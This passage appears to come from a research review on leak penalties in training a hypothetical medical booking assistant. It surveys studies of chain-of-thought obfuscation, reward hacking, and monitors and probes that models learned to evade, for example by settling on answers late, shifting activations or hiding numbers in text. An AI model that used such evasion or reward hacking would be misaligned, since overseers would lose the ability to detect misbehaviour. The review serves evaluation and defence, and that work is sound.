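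OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of frontier models, and recommends great caution even with light pressure. It suggests having a separate model summarise or sanitise the reasoning if users need to see it. The same arrangement would work for the booking assistant, which could reason freely about the patient's insurance if another program removed the details before an outside contractor opened the log.

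### Training that grades only the output

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant's reasoning even when no grader reads it. Penalising only the email therefore may not preserve the reasoning as independent evidence of what the assistant is doing.

The training method in Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a relative of GRPO, shows why. For each prompt, it changes the weights in the direction

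Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(zᵢ,ₜ)

where zᵢ,ₜ is token t of sample i, with its probability taken given the prompt and the earlier tokens, and Aᵢ is the sample's reward minus the group average. The tokens include the reasoning as well as the output. A good output therefore makes the reasoning before it more likely, whatever that reasoning contained.

Suppose half of the booking assistant's samples mention the policy number in the reasoning. The email quotes the number in 60% of those samples and in 10% of the rest. With λ = 1 and every booking successful, samples whose reasoning mentions the number receive an average reward of 0.4, and the others receive 0.9. The overall average is 0.65, so A averages −0.25 for reasoning that mentions the number and +0.25 for reasoning that does not. Training therefore makes these mentions rarer, even though the scanner never checks the reasoning.

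If emails leak the number less often when the reasoning omits it, this change is harmless and perhaps useful. It is a problem if the emails keep leaking the number in a form the scanner misses. The developer could previously find warning of a leak in the reasoning, but the training that taught the assistant to evade the scanner may also have removed that warning.

Baker and colleagues warned that training a model's outputs to follow usage policies could also affect its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2025 paper by Drori and colleagues, *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought*, for this risk.

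In their own experiments, they did not penalise the reasoning. They trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, on tasks that rewarded something other than what the prompt asked for. For comparison, they trained copies on a correct reward. A monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, then read each chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

| Task in the prompt | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that broke the task's intent | Monitor's score |
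|---|---|---|---|
| Write a response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's answer to Claude's | 98% | 0.02 |
| Solve a coding problem | Passing some tests and failing others | 62% | 0.16 |

The figures are averages over the three models. The score combines the share of hacks caught with how well the monitor avoided false alarms, and a perfect monitor would get 1. The monitor failed mostly by missing hacks, flagging only 18% of them. The copies trained on the correct reward almost never broke the intent of the first two tasks, but did so in 11% to 15% of cases on the third.

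### Uninformative reasoning without a code

These models misled the monitor without disguising their reasoning. On the writing task, they reasoned mainly about keeping to the word limit, then wrote responses up to three times that length. On the scoring task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. Yan and Hewitt think that models mostly discuss what is in the prompt, while training teaches them to act on the reward. On the coding task, some training runs reduced the reasoning to a few uninformative words. The monitor did better when the reasoning still contained a draft solution to check.

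Replacing the weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with gpt-5.6-luna raised the average score by 0.09, but brought no gain on the scoring task, where there was nothing to find. The conflict between prompt and reward wasn't essential to the result. Removing the word limit from the prompt barely changed the average score on the writing task, which was 0.19 instead of 0.21.

But some of the reasoning that passed the monitor still influenced the output. The researchers gave chains of thought from the trained models to untrained ones and had them finish the response. On the writing task, reasoning that only listed many topics to cover made the untrained models break the limit about as often as reasoning that openly stated the aim. A reader could guess that a long list of topics would lead to a long answer, so the list was not a code. The monitor was checking for signs of a different aim and did not always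 flag such a list.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model compare outputs that earned different rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then trained the original model again, with this description in the prompt for half the samples, and updated it as if the description had not been there. They wanted the model to mention the real objective in its reasoning even when the prompt did not describe it.

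After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the hacks on average, up from 18%. The average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37, and a related score for recognising which reward had trained the model rose from 0.17 to 0.59. False alarms also increased, especially for correctly trained models on the scoring task. The hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made the misbehaviour easier to detect.

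The remedy would help with only some leak penalties. If a helpfulness grader favours emails that describe the patient's cover, the rewards differ, and a description could reveal the pattern. But comparing rewards can't reveal an encoded policy number if including it earns exactly the same reward as leaving the number out.

The reward in this experiment depended only on the output, as it would for a developer who scans only final outputs, such as emails, for leaks. But it directly rewarded the unwanted behaviour, whereas a correct leak penalty discourages every leak it detects. The result therefore applies most clearly when another part of the reward favours disclosure that the scanner misses. In that case, the developer should not expect to find the leak mentioned in the reasoning.

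The effect may also extend to tasks not used in training. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*. This is broader generalisation than in the story task, where the names were new but the stories and questions were of the same kind as before. Training the booking assistant against a scanner on emails to clinics could therefore also make its reasoning less informative when it writes to a pharmacy. Checking its reasoning only on bookings would not reveal the change.

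### An older parallel in text classifiers

Researchers met a related problem before developers trained chatbots with reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) wanted a network to classify tweets without using information about the writer's race, gender or age. The first part, the encoder, turned each tweet into a list of numbers. The second part used these numbers to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user.

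They added an opponent, a second classifier that tried to predict the protected attribute from the same numbers. The encoder's training objective was to minimise

L(task) − L(opponent)

where L is the error of each classifier. The encoder thus learned to help with the task and to make the opponent fail, while the opponent kept learning to do better. This opponent was harder to escape than a fixed word list, because it could adapt whenever the encoder changed.

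The opponent's accuracy fell to around 50%, which is chance because the two groups were balanced, but the encoder still carried the attribute. When the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design as the opponent on the same data, it recovered the attribute in every case.

| Task and attribute | Fresh classifier, encoder trained without an opponent | Fresh classifier, encoder trained with an opponent |
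|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| User mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| User mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| User mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The training removed some information about race and much less about gender and age. On tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier did slightly better for sentiment and race, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger opponents, heavier penalties and several opponents at once. Using five opponents lowered the classifier's accuracy for sentiment and race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no method removed the information completely, and none was best in every setting.

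The tasks did not depend on the attributes, so keeping them would have done little to improve the encoder's performance. The information that remained was probably a result of incomplete removal more than learned disguise. The researchers found that rare words partly explained it, perhaps because the encoder had seen them too seldom to unlearn their association with one group. The narrower lesson for leak detectors is that a detector used in training can stop detecting the information entirely while another of the same design, trained afterwards, still detects it.

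Methods have improved, but later work has not overturned this finding. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that adversarial removal is often incomplete, and that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after several newer methods. It attributes this to methods that protect against one class of classifier but leave patterns that another class can use.

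Their alternative reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the numbers and the attribute, instead of training against a particular opponent. Roughly, it reflects whether any function of the numbers, from a very broad family, correlates with a function of the attribute. Under suitable conditions, it is zero only when the numbers and the attribute are independent, in which case no classifier could predict the attribute better than chance. In practice, the researchers have to estimate the measure from samples and balance reducing it against keeping the numbers useful for the main task. Akbari and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods at the same level of task performance. The method works on a network's internal numbers, though, so a developer can't simply apply it to the wording of an email.

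### Who could read what the models hid

The experiments on reasoning either returned the hidden content to the model that wrote it or did not show that the text contained it. The older classifiers recovered attributes from internal numbers that outside readers would not normally see.

The closest work on communication concerns hidden messages between models. Schulz and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 study by Mathew and colleagues, as evidence that such messages can emerge when reinforcement learning works against a monitor. Skaf and colleagues describe the study as a case of one language model passing information to another under pressure from its environment. This is closer to a leak than the coin task is, because the writer and the reader are different. But the reader is still part of the system of models, not an unprepared outsider such as a clinic receptionist.

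Schulz and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to hide given numbers in ordinary-looking answers. The reward increased with the share of numbers that a program could decode and decreased as a monitor rated the answers more suspicious. The model learned to do this within about a hundred steps. The prompt supplied the encoding scheme, and the training rewarded the model for conveying the numbers, which a sensible leak penalty would not do.

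None of these studies tested whether a leak penalty leads a model to send a protected item to an outside recipient who can then read it.

| Study | What training penalised or rewarded | What stayed hidden | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skaf and colleagues, arithmetic | Penalised ways of writing an operation in the reasoning | Substituted strings, easy for a person to read | The same model |
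| Skaf and colleagues, coins | Penalised the words for the two sides | Substituted strings, shown to be load-bearing | The same model |
| Skaf and colleagues, stories | Penalised characters' names | Substituted strings, including for new names | The same model, though no test forced the substitutes |
| Baker and colleagues | Penalised reasoning that revealed cheating | Intent to cheat | Nobody, as far as the experiment showed |
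| Yan and Hewitt | Rewarded outputs that broke the task's intent | The aim that training had rewarded | Nobody, though some reasoning steered untrained models |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Penalised recoverable attributes in internal numbers | Leftover information about authors | A freshly trained classifier |
| Mathew and colleagues | Reinforcement learning against a monitor | Communication between models | Another model |
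| Schulz and colleagues, messaging | Rewarded decodable numbers and penalised suspicion | Communication through a supplied code | A program that knew the code |

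## Experiments in which penalties reduced the behaviour itself

In the closest published test of a leak penalty on outgoing messages, Lan and colleagues penalised assistants for including restricted keywords. Most of the assistants then leaked less, even when a semantic judge counted the leaks. However, the assistants got no reward for getting restricted information past the keyword list, so the experiment shows what a leak penalty can do when disguising a leak brings no benefit.

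### A keyword penalty on emails and chat messages

The researchers had GPT-4 write 729 short cases and used 590 for training, 66 for validation and 73 for testing. In each case, a user asks an assistant to write an email or chat message, and the assistant's files contain both information the task requires and information the assistant should withhold. In one case, the user wants to book a restaurant for a private event, and the assistant can see the date and the number of guests, but also a bank reference and a note about the user's diabetes. For each item of information, GPT-4 chose a short keyword that would very probably appear in the message if the assistant used that item.

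The reward was the share of required keywords present minus the share of restricted keywords present:

R = |A_present| / |A| − |D_present| / |D|

where A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones. A reply in the wrong format earned −1.

Suppose the medical booking has three required keywords and two restricted ones. A message with all three required keywords and neither restricted one earns 1. If the assistant also includes the policy number, which is restricted, the reward drops to 0.5. An empty message earns 0, so the assistant can't collect the full reward by saying nothing.

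The program searched only the final message. Before writing it, the model reasoned about whether sharing each piece of personal information was appropriate, but the content of this reasoning did not affect the reward. Lan's models could therefore discuss restricted items openly while deciding what to leave out. The experiments by Skaf and colleagues, by contrast, penalised the reasoning.

The table gives the share of test cases that met each condition, before and after training.

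| Model | Every required keyword | No restricted keyword | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9% → 43.7% | 37.5% → 59.4% | 4.7% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1% → 51.6% | 31.2% → 57.8% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 67.2% | 46.9% → 75.0% | 29.7% → 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% → 82.8% | 38.8% → 89.1% | 24.5% → 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% → 79.7% | 61.9% → 79.7% | 38.1% → 62.5% |
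| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% → 64.1% | 51.6% → 78.1% | 37.5% → 50.0% |

All six models got better at leaving out restricted keywords, and four also included the required ones more often. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B included the required keywords slightly less often. Nearly all of the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the researchers scored 64 of the 73 test cases. If so, the two declines amount to one case and two cases, respectively. The figures for untrained Mistral and Llama instead fit totals of 49 and 42, so their scores before and after training may not cover the same cases.

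The tradeoff was worse for a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. This 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, left out all restricted keywords in 75.0% of cases, up from 29.7%, but included everything required in only 60.1%, down from 73.4%.

### Scoring by a judge that played no part in training

Those results provide little evidence about disguise, because the test used the same kind of keyword list as the reward. The transfer test on PrivacyLens is more informative, because GPT-4o read the assistant's final action and decided whether it revealed any sensitive information. If the trained models had merely reworded restricted items instead of quoting them, GPT-4o should have found about as many leaks as before.

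Microsoft published all the leak rates and helpfulness scores. In the table, "prompted" means the untrained model had instructions to reason about privacy first.

| Model | Leak rate: untrained | Prompted | Trained | Helpfulness (0–3): untrained | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
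| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training lowered the leak rate of both Qwen models by about a third and left their helpfulness roughly unchanged. This is good evidence that the models withheld more. The PrivacyLens cases were also unlike the training data, with much longer contexts and detailed tool use.

Llama's leak rate did not fall. It was already low, probably in part because Llama often failed at the task, as its helpfulness score of 1.05 suggests. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan's dissertation, also gives leak rates for only those responses that scored 2 or 3 for helpfulness. Among these, Llama's rate fell from 38.9% to 29.4% and Mistral's from 46.6% to 29.6%, although across all responses Mistral leaked slightly more after training than with the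 prompt alone.

Keyword matches fell by more than judged leaks did. The share of Mistral's test messages containing a restricted keyword fell by about four-fifths, from 61.2% to 10.9%, while its leak rate on PrivacyLens fell by about a third. Mistral may have withheld information less consistently in an unfamiliar setting. It may also have reworded some restricted information instead of withholding it. Scoring the same messages with both the keyword list and the judge would have helped separate these explanations, but the published results use the list on one set of cases and the judge on the other.

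*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small model from early 2024 wrote PrivacyLens's lists of sensitive items, and that these lists often include information the recipient asked for. In one case, a user emails a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the list of sensitive items includes the dates she is available. An assistant that does what she asked is therefore counted as leaking. Some of the leaks that remained after training may have been proper sharing of this kind.

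The dissertation reports one more transfer test, of Qwen2.5-7B on the ConfAIde benchmark. After training, the model revealed a secret in 30% of its meeting summaries, down from 80%, and left out information that people needed in 15%, up from 10%.

### What the keyword experiment leaves open

An encoded policy number would have earned the same reward as no policy number. When two behaviours earn equal rewards, the one that was already more common tends to stay more common during training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B withheld every restricted keyword in nearly half of the test cases, while messages with an encoded item were presumably very rare or absent.

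The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if another grader had rewarded detail. The researchers also didn't look for encoded content. The keyword list could not have found any, and GPT-4o would probably have missed anything well hidden. It would be surprising if the models had learned to encode items, since doing so earned no reward, but that is an inference from the incentives.

Changing the balance between the two halves of the reward had a modest effect. Cutting the weight on restricted keywords to a quarter raised Qwen2.5-7B's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 33.7% to 38.5%, still well below the untrained model's 50.3%. Cutting the weight on required keywords to a quarter instead gave a leak rate of 32.3% and lowered helpfulness from 2.08 to 2.01.

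The dissertation calls the keyword reward "simple and auditable but coarse". Tamber and colleagues examined the data and found that in 37 of the 729 cases (5.1%), a required keyword and a restricted keyword are identical or one contains the other, so the same characters both earn and lose points. About a tenth of the restricted keywords have four characters or fewer and can match unrelated text. The restaurant booking has a similar fault, because one of its restricted keywords is "private" and the user wants a table for a private event.

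As with any pattern-based detector, the program doesn't penalise a model for leaking a restricted item in different words. But a model also loses points if it rewords a required item, because the program doesn't find the expected keyword. The reward therefore encourages models to copy permitted information word for word, which might make them less inclined to reword in general. That would help explain why the judge found fewer leaks, but nobody has tested it.

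### Rewards that depend on meaning

Two other projects based rewards on good judgement about privacy instead of on keyword matches. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu and colleagues trained a model on real legal cases to judge whether a law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. The laws were the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and the US health privacy law (HIPAA). A correct verdict earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The model sent no messages, so it had no detector to evade.

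Accuracy rose from 70.65% for the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 88.29% for the final one, but little of this gain came from reinforcement learning. General training in reasoning raised accuracy to 79.71%, and imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about legal cases then raised it to 87.36%. Reinforcement learning added the last 0.93 points, which correspond to about one more correct verdict under HIPAA and three under GDPR, out of some 1,270 cases. It helped more on multiple-choice questions about details such as who had sent the information, where accuracy rose from 71.75% to 75.33%.

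*Context Reasoner* shows that models can learn to classify disclosures, which is useful for an assistant or a judge, but it doesn't measure leaks. A model that knows the rules may still break them. The original PrivacyLens study found a sharp gap between how models answered questions about privacy and how they behaved as agents.

PrivacyAlign does measure them, and it bases its reward on human opinion. The researchers generated 1,350 scenarios in which current models leaked, each with two possible messages. Then 599 people marked which messages leaked information or left out something relevant, said which of the two they preferred, and explained why.

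In training, the model wrote four messages for each scenario, and a judge compared every pair on a scale from −2 to +2. A message's reward was its average margin over the other three. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. By itself it judged poorly, and training on its scores made the model worse. It became useful when the researchers gave it what people had said about the two original messages for the same scenario. Like Skaf and colleagues, they deducted points from very short outputs.

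For comparison, Tamber and colleagues trained the same three models with Lan's keyword reward and data. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged all of the models on 200 new scenarios. For each scenario, the judges had access to human annotations of other messages.

| Model | Reward used in training | Leaked | Left out relevant information | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
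| | Keywords | 45.2% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| | Judge with human annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| | Keywords | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| | Judge with human annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| | Keywords | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| | Judge with human annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The keyword rows are an independent replication of Lan's result with different models, scenarios and judges, and leaks fell every time. This is probably the strongest evidence that training against a keyword list can reduce leaks that a semantic judge recognises. But all three models also left out relevant information more often. Nemotron's leak rate fell by 17.8 percentage points, while the share of its messages that neither leaked nor left out relevant information rose by only 2.8 points.

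Training with the human-annotated judge as the reward produced the best overall messages for every model. For Qwen3-8B, the judge and keyword rewards led to almost the same leak rate, and most of the judge's advantage came from messages that left out less. The keyword models also trained on different scenarios, so the differences may not be due to the reward alone.

For a third reward, the researchers trained a separate model to predict people's preferences and leak labels, but not their omission labels, which were too rare to learn from. With that model as the judge, Nemotron's leak rate fell to 27.8%, the lowest of all, but it left out relevant information in 62.4% of cases.

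Two annotators agreed on what counted as a leak 78.4% of the time (Cohen's κ = 0.558). The training had mixed results on other tests. On PrivacyLens, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the Qwen models improved by only about two points.

### When monitoring reduces reward hacking

In the privacy experiments, the models could earn full marks honestly and gained nothing from a hidden leak. Cheating on a task is a harder case because it can increase the model's reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied when penalties stop a model from cheating and when they teach it to evade the monitor.

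The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three settings. In the first, it could pass coding problems by overwriting the tests. In the second, it answered medical questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote biographies and could earn points for detail by making up facts. Like Baker and colleagues, they measured cheating separately from the monitor. They ran every experiment ten times.

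One monitor was a language model, Qwen3 235B, that read the output. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. On the coding task, most runs with simple penalties based on either monitor still ended in cheating.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A simulated monitor that was right 90% or even 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes give a model no pattern to exploit. This suggests that the real monitors' accuracy before training wasn't the main problem.

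The rewards explain why the 90% monitor worked. A cheating solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. If the penalty is 3 points and the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to spread, so after subtracting 0.3 for false alarms, they earned 1.05 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.25 points on average. With a 70% monitor, the same calculation gives 1.4 points for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt, yet that monitor still did no worse than the real monitors.

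Stronger penalties and lower alarm thresholds reduced cheating, while weak penalties had almost no effect. But when the reward depended mostly on the monitor, models were more likely to change their internal activations in ways that misled the probe. At the strongest setting, in which a large penalty grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

The researchers also tried dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. This stopped the models from changing their activations to mislead the probe, but some still learned to write cheating solutions that the probe had never been able to detect. With the language-model judge, dropping outputs did not help.

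Making the training problems easier to solve honestly reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run ended in cheating when the model initially solved 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could solve 49%. The equivalent for the booking assistant would be to train it mostly on appointments it can make without disclosing anything improper.

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in the other two settings. For medical questions, a more capable judge with a lower threshold and an easier set of questions cut the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, without reducing performance. For biographies, the improved judge cut the rate of cheating by 86.2 points, while the simple version had not reduced it. The improved probe cut it by only about 9 points. The probe had detected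 68% of the examples used to build it, but only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared in training.

A penalty can both reduce bad behaviour and damage the detector. The researchers built one probe from examples of cheating in earlier runs of the coding task. Penalising models with this probe in new runs suppressed cheating, but their activations still shifted in the direction that fooled the probe. A developer in this position would have a better-behaved model but could no longer rely on the probe to detect cheating if it returned.

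Taufeeque and colleagues' *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) is the closest earlier work. According to Wong and colleagues, it found that training against a probe can produce either honesty or evasion. Contrary to that study, Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to make a model change its activations to escape a probe. Their models also started cheating without any preparation, whereas the models in the earlier experiments had to be encouraged to cheat, which may explain some of the difference.

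### Training choices that favour withholding

The most important choice is to ensure that disclosure earns no extra reward, as Lan's reward function did. The developer of the booking assistant would therefore have to check every other grader for a hidden bias towards detail. Somebody must also specify what each task requires. GPT-4 did this cheaply for 729 cases but made contradictory lists for some, while PrivacyAlign needed 3,516 human annotations.

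A reward that depends on meaning prevents a model from avoiding the penalty through plain rewording, the easiest disguise for it to find. This kind of reward is slower and more expensive than a keyword search, and it needs a good judge. PrivacyAlign's unaided judge made the model worse, and Wong's judges could be persuaded. On the coding task, explanations after the code appeared in 29% of cheating solutions with a judge, up from 5% without one, and they made the judge less accurate. More capable judges were more robust, even though all the judges had scored about the same before training, so testing a judge's accuracy before training is a poor way to choose one.

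A developer can also keep the model close to its starting point with a larger KL coefficient, β. Cundy and Gleave found that this favoured honesty in their experiments with lie detectors. It works best alongside a large penalty, as the idealised formula for training with a KL term shows. For example, suppose conveying the policy number is worth half a point to the assistant that starts out quoting it in 60% of messages, withholding it in 39% and disguising it in 1%.

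| KL coefficient (β) | Penalty (λ) | Quoted | Withheld | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 47.2% | 50.6% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.6% | 94.4% | 4.0% |

A larger β alone keeps disguised messages from becoming dominant, but the assistant still quotes the number in almost half of its messages. Raising the penalty λ as well removes most of the quoting. This adds few disguised messages, because the ratio of messages that disguise the number to messages that withhold it depends on β and the value of disclosure, not on λ.

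Both changes have drawbacks. A strong KL term also holds back the other things the training is meant to teach, and a large penalty punishes each false alarm heavily. A KL term doesn't guarantee success either, since Wong and colleagues used one in all of their runs. Tamber and colleagues had removed most of the model's reason to disguise anything, and they set β at only 0.002, so their good results don't depend on staying very close to the starting model.

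Keeping some detectors out of training makes it possible to check the result, but weakens the training signal. The held-out detectors should also work differently from the one used in the reward. Wong and colleagues took outputs from three runs in which training had cut the accuracy of the judge used in the reward by 43%, and showed them to three other judges that had not been used in training. The accuracy of these three judges fell by 30% to 34%. They were all language models reading the same text for the same purpose, and they shared many of the first judge's weaknesses.

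A check at run time avoids the risk of teaching evasion because it doesn't change the model's weights. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker cut o3's leak rate from 28.6% to 16.7% in live tests with three tools. The reduction was larger in its tests with two tools, and the check adds work to every message.

Limiting what the model can read is the only one of these choices that rules out encoding, since the assistant can't pass on a policy number it has never seen. AirGapAgent, a 2024 design described in Lan's dissertation, has one model select the data a task needs before a second model deals with outsiders. The first model must then make the privacy judgement, and it can share too much or too little. Lan also notes that private and necessary information are often mixed in the same files. A letter from the patient's doctor might contain both the referral the clinic needs and insurance details it doesn't.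 And if the assistant has to find a clinic that the policy covers, something in the system must read the policy. A separate program could do that and return only the clinic's name, but the developer would then have to build and check that program too.

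## How an evaluation can tell withholding from encoding

When the detector stops flagging leaks after training with a leak penalty, the developer of the booking assistant still has to find out whether the assistant is withholding policy numbers, encoding them or failing to make bookings at all. This requires a measurement that doesn't depend on the detector.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a low score can be misleading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on programming problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test per problem. The model could therefore cheat by writing a program that only returned the expected answer to that test. Hidden tests exposed most such programs.

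Zhou and Tao used three monitors in the reward, one at a time. Two of them measured how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, since a cheating model can settle almost at once. Both cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from what remained, and compared that answer with its final one. One did this at five points in the reasoning and the other at one. The third monitor was a probe that read the model's internal activations. Before training, all three separated cheating from honest programs moderately well, scoring between 0.73 and 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed.

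| Monitor in the reward | Monitor's score after training | Cheating, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early settling, five points | 0 (median) | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Early settling, one point | 0 (median) | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Activation probe | About one in a billion | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

Without a monitor, the model cheated in 98.4% of its programs. Two runs with the one-point monitor differed only in their seed and both had a median score of zero, but one cheated 93.0% of the time and the other 9.4%. The average score was no better a guide to cheating, because the run that cheated most had the lowest average of the three.

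In the runs with heavy cheating, the model learned to open with general remarks and settle on its answer after the point that the monitor checked. The penalty made this easy because it applied only to samples that settled earlier than their group's average, so a group that settled uniformly late lost no reward.

The low cheating rates also need careful interpretation. In the run with 9.4% cheating, 56.2% of the programs failed even the visible test. About 21% of those that passed it were cheating, compared with about 97% or more in the heavily cheating runs.

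The probe failed because the training code read it after an added exchange about whether the model had been truthful, whereas Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations at the end of the program. At the later position, the score was close to zero from the first recorded step, whatever the model did. A developer watching only the score could have concluded that the penalty had worked immediately.

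Zhou and Tao call for a separate check of behaviour whenever a monitor is part of the training reward. They acknowledge that three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each result occurs. But two runs with the same score and very different behaviour are enough to show that the score can't distinguish withholding from encoding.

The hidden tests were the separate check in this experiment. An equivalent check for a leak penalty would test whether anyone could learn the protected item from what the assistant wrote.

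### Detectors kept out of training

The easiest check is to run a held-out detector of a different kind from the one in the reward, such as the semantic judge in Lan and colleagues' transfer test. This is most useful when both detectors score the same messages before and after training. If keyword matches fall by 90% but the judge detects as many leaks as before, the assistant is probably rewording the information. If both fall, the assistant may be withholding more, or it may have switched to a form that neither detector catches.

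A second judge adds less if the reward already uses one, because it may share the first one's weaknesses, as Wong and colleagues found. The developer should also measure a held-out detector's accuracy on the trained assistant's own messages. Zhou and Tao's probe scored highest of the three monitors before training but was uninformative during training.

### Changing the protected item

A developer can look for an encoded item without knowing the code. The assistant makes the same booking many times with different policy numbers in its files, and a reader tries to guess from each message which number the assistant had. If the assistant withholds the number completely, the number doesn't affect the messages, and no reader can do better than chance.

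For an even choice between two policy numbers, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV is the total variation distance between the messages written with one number and those written with the other. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, which gives 50%, and 1 if they never overlap, which gives 100%.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a formal guessing game. A challenger puts a secret in a model's context. The player sends the model ordinary requests and guesses the secret from its replies. Before the game, the player gives the same model secrets it has chosen and uses the replies to train a reader to identify the secret. The reader can therefore learn any link between secrets and replies, including one nobody thought to look for.

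In an experiment by Fairoze and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did routine tasks with a random selection of facts about a user in its context. The trained reader had to determine whether a given fact had been in the context. Its advantage, the rate at which it correctly answered yes minus the rate at which it wrongly answered yes, was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a semantic judge that only looked for stated facts.

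Part of this difference arises because the judge wrongly answered yes only 2.4% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, the trained reader identified 14.0% of the facts that were present, and the judge identified 8.2%. The experiment also covered only one user's profile.

Numbers gave stronger results. Fairoze and colleagues told eight models to protect a random number and then gave them harmless requests. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. But trained readers recovered every two-digit number from the replies of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit numbers from Opus's replies. For eight-digit numbers, the best result was 41% of digits correct, from Gemini's replies, compared with 10% for guessing. These are the best figures across many requests and several kinds of reader. Open-ended requests leaked almost nothing, and for two of the models no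 reader beat chance on numbers with four or more digits.

Nobody had trained these models to use a code. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the leakage comes from suppression, in which a model avoids writing the number it has to protect, even where that number would sometimes have come up by chance, so a reader can learn from its absence. When Opus had a one-line instruction to keep the number private, readers got 5.4% of digits right, which is no better than guessing. With a long and emphatic instruction, they got 64.3% right. When the context contained several numbers, readers could recover only the protected one.

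A positive result therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is encoding anything, because trying to withhold information can also leave a trace. Holtzman and West found such a trace in stories that conspicuously avoided a secret word. How much a reader learns from one message can help separate the two explanations. Avoidance usually narrows the possibilities only a little, whereas a single email could encode a complete policy number.

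A negative result doesn't rule out encoding, since the reader may be too weak or have seen too few examples. There are only 100 two-digit numbers, so a reader can train on examples of nearly all of them. With ten-digit policy numbers, it would have to learn a rule that works for numbers it has never seen.

Rare encoding is also easy to miss. Suppose the assistant encodes the number in 2% of its messages and withholds it in the rest. A reader who knows the code and has to name the last digit would be right in

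0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.8%

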